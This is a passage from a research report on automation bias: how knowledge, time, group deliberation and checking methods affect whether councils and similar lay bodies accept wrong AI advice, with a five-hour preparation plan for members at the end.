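Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how reliance on AI advice varies with knowledge of AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance was highest among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to feel they understand something but not enough to see its limits.

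If the same applies to councils, the member at greatest risk may be the one who has used a chatbot a few times and liked it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not teach anyone about AI, so their results can't show that a short introduction makes a cautious person too trusting. They also wrote in June 2023, when far fewer people had used a chatbot, so someone with "a little" experience then may differ from someone with a little experience now.

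*What is Human in Judgment?* used the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers suggest that the cadets' training in AI and high-stakes decisions helped. The academy's selection of students could also explain some of the difference. So could what people learned about AI between the two tests, since the public did the task at least two years earlier.

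People's belief in their own expertise may matter as well as their actual expertise. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which novices tended to over-rely on AI and experts to under-rely on it. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. A retired builder on a parish council could likewise ignore a correct AI estimate for a new roof, and so could a member who only feels like an expert on roofs.

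### Judges with training and authority

Judges have professional training and full power to reject a recommendation, which makes them a useful test of whether these are enough.

In the Kentucky reform, the risk tool recommended that judges release 90% of defendants immediately without requiring money. According to Green and Chen's summary of Stevenson's study, the actual rate peaked at 35%. The judges didn't defer to the tool, but it is less clear whether they relied on it too little, because a judge may have good reasons to demand bail from someone with a low risk score, such as the seriousness of the charge.

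Green and Chen also write that the Kentucky scores had no effect on racial disparities. But in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's account of the reform, judges overrode low scores more often for black defendants. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless other changes cancelled out the effect of those overrides, so Kentucky is weak evidence for selective adherence.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured the effect of advice more directly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests. In each case, a judge decided whether to require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from a risk assessment tool, which used the person's age and criminal history.

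The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. A decision counted as wrong if the judge released someone who went on to commit a crime or demanded bail from someone who wouldn't have.

By itself, the tool would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, so the judge was right to reject much of its advice. Legal training and the power to overrule the tool kept the judge from following it blindly, but did not enable the judge to reliably tell its good advice from its bad.

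Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. Much stronger models have since replaced Llama 3, so this result isn't a reason to expect current AI to do badly at the task.

Like the Dane County judge, a part-time council has the authority to reject advice, but it rarely has the judge's training. If a judge who decides bail every day couldn't spot the tool's mistakes, a council that approves one land sale a year probably can't spot an AI system's mistakes just by reading its recommendation.

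### Ten seconds to decide

Most laboratory studies create time pressure with a countdown. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, participants had ten seconds to estimate the percentage of tumour cells for half of the 20 images, both alone and with AI help.

The countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. These mistakes were larger with the countdown, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference was significant because there were so few mistakes in each group.

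People did move significantly further towards the AI's estimate. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Reliance fell by about the same amount with each step up in experience, for example from under five years to between five and ten. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides very little evidence about novices in a hurry.

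Relying more on the AI when rushed may have been sensible. The experts' estimates were off by 13.6 points on average when they worked alone without a countdown, and by 12.2 when they worked with both AI and a countdown. If a tool makes hurried people more accurate than unhurried people without it, some extra reliance is reasonable, even though they will accept more of the tool's mistakes.

Earlier experiments conflict on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. People under time pressure relied on it more in a 2008 study by Rice and others, but less in a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey. Rosbach and colleagues, who cite both studies, suggest that the effect depends on the task. One possible reason is that looking at advice takes time, so a person with only a few seconds may skip it and go with their first impression. Following the advice is quicker when it is already on the screen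 and one click accepts it, which is closer to how a consent agenda works.

People in a crisis can also reject good advice. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft. The crew was under extreme stress, far more than any council agenda would cause.

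More time doesn't always help, either. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people spent a median of 12.4 seconds on the cases they got right and 11.9 seconds on those they got wrong. People chose how long to spend, though, and may have spent longer on the harder cases, which could hide a benefit from extra time. But rereading a paragraph won't reveal an error if the paragraph doesn't contain the fact needed to spot it.

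### Too few hours in a month

Rosbach and colleagues note that even in hospitals, time pressure usually comes from the number of cases rather than from a countdown. The same is true of a council. Participants in a laboratory study have to look at every image, however briefly, but a councillor who runs out of time may never open some of the reports.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a body accepts every recommendation that it doesn't check, and rejects a wrong one only if a check finds the error. If it checks a share *s* of the items, chosen without knowing where the errors are, and its detection rate is *d*, then

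over-reliance = 1 − *s* × *d*

The lone member in the earlier worked example, who checks a quarter of the items with a detection rate of 0.3, accepts 92.5% of the wrong recommendations. Over-reliance falls to 85% if they double either their hours, so that they check half the items, or their detection rate, to 0.6. If they double both, it falls to 70%.

Time and expertise are multiplied in this model, so having plenty of one helps little when the other is scarce. An engineer with a detection rate of 0.9 who has time to check only one item in 20 accepts 95.5% of the wrong recommendations. A lay member who checks every item but has a detection rate of 0.02 for engineering errors still accepts 98% of those errors.

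In the model, a shortage of hours also differs from the time pressure in a countdown experiment. A countdown can reduce *d*, because people look less carefully, but it leaves *s* at 1. A shortage of hours mainly reduces *s*. A council can therefore have very high over-reliance because nobody read the papers, even if none of its members trusts AI too much.

The assumption that bodies accept whatever they haven't checked may be too pessimistic, because members can postpone an item or ask the clerk about it, and a neighbour may turn up to object. The assumption is most accurate for routine items with a deadline, such as the monthly payments.

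Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving lay people a realistic packet of documents with planted errors. They could allow some people two hours and others ten over the same fortnight, and record which documents each person opens. That would show whether the people with less time miss errors because they read carelessly or because they never reach them.

### How strong is the evidence on each?

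There is fairly good evidence that inexperienced people accept more wrong advice when it takes training to see the error. The mammography and aneurysm experiments both show this, and the cadets' results fit it. The size of the effect for a lay board is unknown. It could be large for an engineering report and close to zero for a fee that anyone could check by phone. Experts may also rely on AI too little, so a board of confident professionals wouldn't necessarily use it better than a lay board.

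The laboratory evidence supports only a small claim about lack of time. In one experiment with 28 experts, a ten-second limit made people rely somewhat more on the AI but did not make them abandon correct answers more often. The argument that boards accept more wrong advice because members have too few hours a month is based on arithmetic and the surveys of members' hours. That argument is strong wherever boards approve papers that nobody has read, but none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

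## Does deciding as a group help?

Most part-time bodies decide by discussion and vote, but nearly everyone in the experiments so far decided alone. Working in a group doesn't reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. In the experiment most like a committee decision, small groups accepted more wrong advice than individuals did, and in a flight simulator, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Sharing the work helped when each person expected feedback on their own checking.

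### More eyes, less effort

A group should find more errors than one member would alone. In the earlier worked example, seven independent readers, each with a detection rate of 30%, found 92% of the errors in the papers they all checked. But a member who knows that six other people have the same paper may read it less carefully, or not at all. Psychologists call this **social loafing**, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

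A large board can catch more errors than one member working alone even if its members loaf quite a lot. For seven members to do no better than one, each member's detection rate would have to fall from 30% to about 5%, since 1 − 0.95⁷ is about 0.30. With only two members, it would have to fall to about 16%. These figures count an error as caught once any member finds it, but in a meeting that member still has to persuade a majority.

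### Groups with a reoffending score

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, directly compared individuals with groups. They recruited 326 people online; 93 worked alone and 233 in 92 groups of two or three. Participants read short profiles of criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American states have used.

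Everyone began with practice cases and learned the right answers, so they could see that the tool was often wrong. They then judged six more defendants without feedback. Group members discussed each case in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer before moving on. Participants earned 40 cents for each correct answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
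| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Groups followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out.

They cancelled out because this AI was so weak. It was right on only 56.7% of the profiles that Chiang and colleagues drew the six cases from. If an AI is right in a share *x* of cases, the groups' rates in the table give more correct decisions than the individuals' rates when

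0.13*x* > 0.15(1 − *x*)

which means when *x* is above about 54%. COMPAS was barely over that line. With the same rates and an AI that is right 90% of the time, groups would decide correctly in about 72% of cases and individuals in about 61%. People would presumably trust a better tool more, so these aren't forecasts. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the over-reliance figures alone that groups decide worse.

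Whether groups do better than individuals also depends on the stakes. Out of 100 recommendations from that better tool, groups would accept 1.5 more wrong ones than individuals and reject about 12 fewer right ones. The individuals' caution would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did at least eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible for a land sale, but not for most agenda items.

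### The AI as starting point and tiebreaker

The chat logs give some idea of why groups agreed with the AI more. The chatroom opened with a message stating the AI's prediction, and many groups started their discussion there. One member's first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Other people worked out their own view and then cited the AI to support it. Some groups that could not agree used the AI's prediction to decide. In one, a member suggested "let's just go with the machine".

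The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the individuals also saw the AI's prediction before they decided. But only groups have to break ties, and this could explain most of the difference. Suppose each group member would accept wrong advice 53% of the time, as the individuals did, that groups of three follow the majority, and that pairs who disagree go with the AI. A pair then accepts wrong advice unless both members reject it, which gives 1 − 0.47² = 78%. A group of three accepts it 54% of the time. With 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, the average is 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. The same method predicts under-reliance of 23% and overall agreement of 74%, and the observed figures were 24% and 73%.

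The close fit may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores the discussion and treats members' opinions as independent. But if the calculation is roughly right, the groups didn't trust the AI any more than the individuals did and needed some way to settle disagreements.

Groups could also overrule the AI decisively. In one chat, a member was ready to accept the AI's prediction that a defendant would reoffend. Another objected that it was only a second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and the others agreed at once. When groups rightly rejected the AI's advice, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the AI's answer when everyone has a weak opinion and reject it when one member has a strong one. If so, a council relies on a member who knows about drains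 to reject a bad drainage report.

A dispute also makes an algorithm more attractive as an adviser. Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making*, found in five studies that consumers were less averse to algorithms when they decided jointly than when they decided alone, because they wanted a neutral party. Algorithms were especially popular when the partners had different goals. These were consumer choices, but a divided council could easily favor an AI-drafted report for the same reason, since neither faction wrote it. The report could still be biased, as the hypothetical playground tool was.

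Councils can vote, and in England the chair has a casting vote, so they don't need an AI to break ties. But voting only amplifies whichever way most members lean. If seven members each have an independent 30% chance of accepting a piece of wrong advice, a majority accepts it 13% of the time. That rises to 97% if each member's chance is 80%. So a vote is poor protection on a technical item that most members would have accepted on their own.

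### Fairness and diverse groups

In Chiang and colleagues' study, accuracy differed less by defendants' race when people decided in groups. Individuals were right about 48.4% of Black defendants, 14 percentage points lower than for White defendants. Groups were right about 56.9% of Black defendants and 58.7% of White defendants, a gap of 1.8 points. This is encouraging for bodies that decide about people, such as a hardship fund's trustees, but groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other two main fairness measures or in selective adherence.

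Groups whose members thought differently relied on the AI less. Before the experiment, participants judged eight defendants without AI, which showed how far race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions. The 13 groups in which every member leaned in a clearly different direction agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other 79 groups. This counts somewhat against the tiebreaking explanation, since people who think differently should have more ties to break.

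The diverse groups were no more accurate, and on one measure they were less fair. Given two defendants who were identical except for race, they predicted reoffending 23 percentage points less often for the Black defendant. These results come from only 13 groups, so they are not a good reason to choose board members by how they think.

### Crews and control rooms

Aviation researchers had asked the same question decades earlier. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka et al. (2000) tested whether two-person crews resist automation bias better than one person. Skitka's report to NASA evidently describes the same experiment, in which 48 students flew a simulator alone and 96 flew it in pairs. An automated aid prompted them to respond to events, but it failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always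 right.

Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. If the second person had checked independently and as well as a lone pilot, pairs would have missed only about 0.6 events, and 48 pairs are enough to detect a drop that large.

The co-pilots had to do multiplication problems while watching the instruments, so they may have been busy rather than lazy. A board member with the rest of the agenda to read is in a similar position. In the same experiment, students who learned about both kinds of error beforehand followed fewer false instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after the usual training) but missed just as many unannounced events. Simply telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference.

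In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how often people checked an automated system's diagnoses. Their 36 participants, almost all students, ran a simulated chemical plant and could click to compare each diagnosis with the raw data. Half believed they shared this job with a partner at the next workstation. Those who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those who thought they had a partner fully checked an average of 85.

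Two partners together covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than one person working alone. If both had checked as much as the people working alone, and had chosen what to check independently, they would have covered about 137. So loafing cut the coverage the second person should have added by roughly half. Loafing also increased slightly over the 48-minute session, as people who shared the job checked less and people working alone checked more.

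In that experiment the automation never failed, so the participants who loafed missed nothing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and two partners together found no more than one person alone. But this happened only when participants thought the researchers would evaluate the team as a whole. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person alone.

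That last result is the most useful one in this literature for a council. NALC advises that minutes should not record who said what, which makes English councillors' situation more like that of the participants who loafed. Dividing the papers among named members would make each member's work identifiable, as it was for the participants who didn't loaf, and would also cover more of the packet.

Adding people can make detection worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who studied security at nuclear sites, in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. For example, if one guard catches 90% of intruders and each additional guard lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two or three guards together catch about 94%, but five catch only 83%. Lay members start from a much lower detection rate, so a board has less to lose from an extra reader than a nuclear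 site has from an extra guard.

There is much less evidence on loafing with generative AI. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 96 computing students after three individual assignments and three team assignments. The share of responses that mentioned running tests on AI output fell from 33.2% for individual work to 13.8% for teamwork, and the share reporting no verification rose from 7.4% to 32.6%. These changes may not reflect loafing, because the share of students who didn't use AI at all rose by almost as much, from 12.9% to 33.7%, and they had nothing to verify. The first team assignment also involved no coding, so there was no code to test. The study is therefore weak evidence that teams check AI output less.

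### A second opinion

A member who doubts an AI-drafted paper might ask one colleague's opinion instead of raising it with the whole board. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested a similar situation. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw the judgement of another person who had read the review without AI.

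In the first experiment, with 428 people, a second opinion from a peer reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, so accuracy stayed about the same. When the peer disagreed with the AI, participants became less likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. The results were similar in another experiment, with 516 people, when participants thought the second opinion came from a second AI system.

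Some of these peers were bad advisers. One set agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews, and since the AI was right on 15 of the 20, those peers could have been right on at most 11. A retired engineer's opinion on a drainage report should help much more. Half of the participants also finished the first experiment in under three minutes, although the reviews came to more than 5,600 words, so most can't have read them properly. The experiment is therefore a poor test of careful deliberation, though it may reflect how members make rushed decisions near the end of a long meeting.

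A third experiment let 336 people decide when to ask for the second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but only if their peers usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may be more careful to begin with. Still, asking a colleague only about the items that look doubtful seems better than asking about every item.

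In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) asked 128 pairs of people, who talked to each other, to find the most efficient of ten travel routes, first by themselves and then with advice from an imperfect AI. Pairs did worse when they had to consider eight constraints instead of four, and when they had only probabilities for things like traffic. The AI's advice improved their answers in all conditions. The improvement did not come from agreeing with the AI more, so Salimzadeh and Gadiraju attribute it to pairs combining the advice with their own judgement.

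This fits the idea that people use advice better after they have reached their own answer. A board could do the same by discussing an item before looking at the AI's recommendation. But every pair decided before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show that the order mattered. Nobody did the task alone, so it also can't show that pairs beat individuals.

### From a chatroom to a council chamber

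Chiang and colleagues' participants were anonymous strangers who met once. Board members know one another, which could help or hurt. They can ask a member who used to be an accountant about the accounts, but they may also assume that person has already checked the accounts and not check themselves.

A chair can get members to check a report more by asking each in turn what they made of it, or less by hurrying through the agenda. The chatroom had no chair, and its participants had to agree unanimously. The need for unanimity probably made the AI more useful as a tiebreaker than it would be on a board that votes, which is one reason to expect real boards to over-rely on AI less than those groups did.

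Having staff in the room probably also reduces deference in some ways and increases it in others. If the clerk is there, a member can check a fee with one question, which no participant in these experiments could do. But objecting to an AI-drafted report then means criticising the person who presented it, whereas participants could reject a COMPAS prediction without offending anyone. Members also already adopt most of what their officials recommend.

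An audience may notice errors, as the river conservation group apparently did in Kingsland, but it may also make members less willing to disagree. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, participants went along with a human group when they answered in public but not when they answered in private. An AI that gave reasons swayed people as much as the human group did, and they seemed to have changed their minds. Some members could therefore vote with everyone else for an AI-drafted paper despite private doubts, and others could vote for it because its reasoning had persuaded them.

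Having to seek re-election may make members more careful, but the evidence on accountability from aviation is mixed. Mosier and three colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable for how they used automation, and this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of this attempt double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. In any case, the threat of losing a seat must be weak on the many parish councils that can't fill their seats, and most charity trustees never face voters.

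The chatroom enforced participation more strictly than a real meeting does. Participants who did nothing for a minute got a reminder, and after two minutes the software removed them from the group. In a real meeting, a councillor who hasn't opened the packet can sit quietly through the whole item and then vote on it.

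## Which checking methods work in the few hours available?

No method researchers have tested stops people from accepting wrong AI advice, and several that reduce over-reliance also seem to make people reject more good advice. A member with five hours before a meeting will probably gain most from checking the AI's text against something outside it that could contradict it, such as a source, a map or the water superintendent, and much less from being warier in general.

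*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on people who use AI advice to get something done. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it, and letting it affect a decision. Nearly all the studies measured the effect on decisions, and few measured doubt or checking directly. So when a method reduces over-reliance, we often can't tell whether people checked more, which is what a council needs, or simply trusted the AI less.

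### Answering before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. They had help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the pictures. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

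When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the three forcing methods combined. The rates for following the complete answer, including the replacement, were 30% and 26%, and that difference was not significant.

Even with forcing, bad advice made people much less accurate. On questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing method and 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the harm. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct compared with 56%).

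The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting 30 seconds. Other evidence for answering first is mixed. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people who recorded an estimate first ended up closer to the algorithm's score than people who saw the score straight away.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer before seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. The questions included hard logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants with no other safeguard still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time when it contradicted their first answer, and they ignored correct advice 34% of the time.

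A council could still ask members to write down their own answers before they see the AI's recommendations, because this takes only a few minutes per item and produces a record that boards rarely have. After a year, the clerk could see how often members had already agreed with the recommendations and how often they changed their answers to match.

The method is harder to use on a staff report than on a picture of a meal, because members need the report's facts to form a view and the recommendation is often on the first page. The clerk could move it to the last page. If AI drafted the whole report, though, a member's own answer may still depend on which facts the AI selected, so the member should also look at an original document, such as the application or the letters from residents.

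Members may not like the extra work. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the system as more complex when it used forcing. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers to questions the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The method might therefore mostly help board members who already read carefully.

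### Asking what a draft assumes

Reviewing a long draft is closer to council work than choosing an ingredient is. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both and some did neither.

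People who considered the assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered the "what if" questions, and did not report a heavier mental load. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a board shouldn't choose a method just because its members like it.

In the simple averages, the assumptions group judged the drafts most accurately. But in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the same group was the least accurate, and its odds of a correct judgement were less than half those of the group without questions. The model also reverses the difference between faulty and sound drafts. Perhaps it mistakenly counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, it would be good evidence for asking about assumptions. That is a guess, though, and for now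 the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

Asking about assumptions still seems worth a few minutes, since some of the worst errors in real papers were things nobody had thought to ask about. A member could also ask what has to happen before the council can lawfully vote, a question Ghosh and colleagues did not test.

### When explanations help

Staff reports nearly always give reasons for their recommendations, and AI tools can do the same. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

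If an AI tool says only that a maze has a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the tool also draws the route, the person can check in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall. But a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

Few explanations let people check an answer the way the line through the maze does. A tool that predicts reoffending might list the facts that most affected its score, such as age and earlier arrests. The list describes how the tool reached its answer, but a judge can't use it to find out whether this defendant will reoffend. People also tend to think a tool is competent simply because it gives an explanation.

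Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true without the explanations. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing the results.

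A later experiment with language models gives some independent support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw an AI answer with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
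|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources helped them tell the two apart. A typical staff report includes both explanations and sources, and when people had both, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they had neither.

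Most people (189 of 308) never opened a source, so they gained nothing directly from the sources. When the AI was wrong and sources were available, people who opened at least one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who opened none. Those who opened a source spent about 2.1 minutes on a question instead of 1.1. They may have been more careful to begin with, but an extra minute per question is little time to spend.

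Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, the AI answered "yes" but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at slightly less than half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. A lay member can check for contradictions like this by hand, without technical training.

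The most useful explanation for a council is one that a member can compare with something else. "No objection, because the site is outside the flood zone" is easy to check if the clerk attaches a flood map with the site marked. Separate figures can also help more than a total. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes hiring research in which giving people ratings on several factors, instead of one overall score, helped. A council choosing a playground could likewise ask for separate price and quality scores.

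### Warnings and training

A general warning that AI can make mistakes takes no time, but Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they cite, medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard warning took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it.

Bo and colleagues had a better result, but only on one of their two tasks. On logic problems, a line reminding participants to verify the advice reduced over-reliance from 56% to 44% without increasing under-reliance. When participants estimated how many beans were in a jar, the reminder did not significantly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad. The researchers also suspect that people would stop noticing the reminder if they saw it every day. Councillors would probably also stop noticing a reminder printed at the foot of every council paper.

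On the logic problems, two stronger methods each cut over-reliance to about 38%: highlighting the words the AI was unsure of, and making participants work out its conclusion themselves. Participants also rejected more of the right advice (48% with highlighting and 42% with working out the conclusion, up from 34%), although these increases could be due to chance. On the bean task, working out the conclusion nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer.

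Warnings may do little because people often already know that a tool makes mistakes. In another experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, 40 students flew a simulator with an automated aid that they knew could be wrong. On average, they thought it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when it was actually 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.9 of its six false instructions and missed 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed only 0.2 of those six. Still, the aided students responded correctly to more events overall (89 out of 100, compared with 84).

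Training works better when it is specific. In the flight experiment with crews, training reduced only one of the two kinds of error, so it may help a council reject a bad recommendation but not help it notice a missing letter. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a study of three tasks in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

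A clerk could write a description like this on half a page, with examples from past papers, such as a zone the town doesn't have, a one-off fee listed as annual, or a reference that doesn't exist. Members could read it in a few minutes. The page should also mention what the tool does well, since people who see an algorithm make mistakes can lose too much confidence in it.

Practice may help too. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular drills to monitor and reduce over-reliance. A council could plant an error in a practice paper, well away from any real vote, and tell members afterwards what they missed. This would also give the council its first estimate of how often it catches errors.

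Practice matters more if members' attention fades over time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. They recommend rotating the people who check. Most of the experiments in this section lasted an hour or less, so they can't show whether a method still works at a council's tenth meeting.

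### Having to justify a decision

Telling people they are responsible seems to do little. It made no significant difference to the pilots in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, and BrainFacts reports that reminding people of their responsibility for a hiring decision did not help either.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a small experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more errors, but this gap disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

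These results may differ because accountability can mean either a vague sense of responsibility or the expectation that someone will look at your work. The expectation seems to matter more, since expecting individual feedback kept people from loafing in the experiments on shared monitoring.

A council could ask each member to write two sentences on every item they have agreed to read, naming one document or person they consulted besides the officer's report and saying what they learned. Asking only for a reason would be weaker, because members could write "I agree with the officer's report" without checking anything. Nobody has tested the stricter rule on councillors. It would take about four minutes an item, and members would soon stop bothering unless the chair read their notes.

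### Looking up a random sample

In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were about how the work felt, so they aren't evidence that these approaches find more errors.

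For references, the benefit of a sample is easy to calculate. Suppose an AI-drafted report has 40 references, four of them invented, and a member looks up ten at random. The member misses all four only if they are all among the 30 references left over. The first invented reference has a 30/40 chance of being there, the second then has a 29/39 chance, and so on. The chance of finding at least one is

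1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

or about 70%. Five references would give a 43% chance and 20 would give 95%. Two members who each look up a different ten therefore do much better than two who look up the same ten.

A clean sample doesn't show that all the report's references are real, since this one would pass three times in ten. But one invented reference is enough reason to send the report back and ask how its author wrote it. Courts already expect lawyers to check their citations. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with invented citations, treating this as a failure of professional verification.

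The 70% assumes that the member always recognises an invented reference. That is reasonable when checking whether a report exists, but much less so for factual claims in general. If four of 40 claims are wrong and the member recognises only 30% of the wrong claims they check, they will find an error only about 27% of the time by checking ten claims at random.

Invented references may also become less common as AI tools search the web. In 2024, Kim and colleagues collected sources from one AI search engine, and every source existed and was relevant. It is then more useful to check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, which means opening the source and finding the passage. Four minutes may be enough to do this for a web page but not for a 90-page study.

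Sampling would probably have exposed the false sources in Tromsø. It would not have revealed that Kingsland had held no public hearing, because the ordinance contained no false claim about a hearing to look up. Sampling also misses wrong assumptions that have genuine references. For example, a school closure plan might cite a real forecast of pupil numbers that is out of date because a new housing estate has since got permission. Members have to find errors like these by asking what the plan assumes and whom to call.

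### Five hours before a meeting

This plan is for the seven-member council in the earlier example, which has 20 AI-drafted items and five hours of preparation per member. The chair first gives each member five items, so that 15 items have two readers and five have one. The experiments on shared monitoring give some support for naming each item's readers.

| Step for each member | Minutes | Support |
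|---|---|---|
| List the decisions and mark the costly or irreversible ones | 15 | Inference |
| Read the page of past AI errors | 15 | Experiments, mainly for wrong recommendations |
| Read the evidence in five items, leaving the recommendations until later | 125 (25 each) | Inference |
| Write down an answer to each item | 20 (4 each) | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Read each recommendation and ask what it assumes and what must happen before the vote | 30 (6 each) | One unclear experiment on assumptions; the rest is inference |
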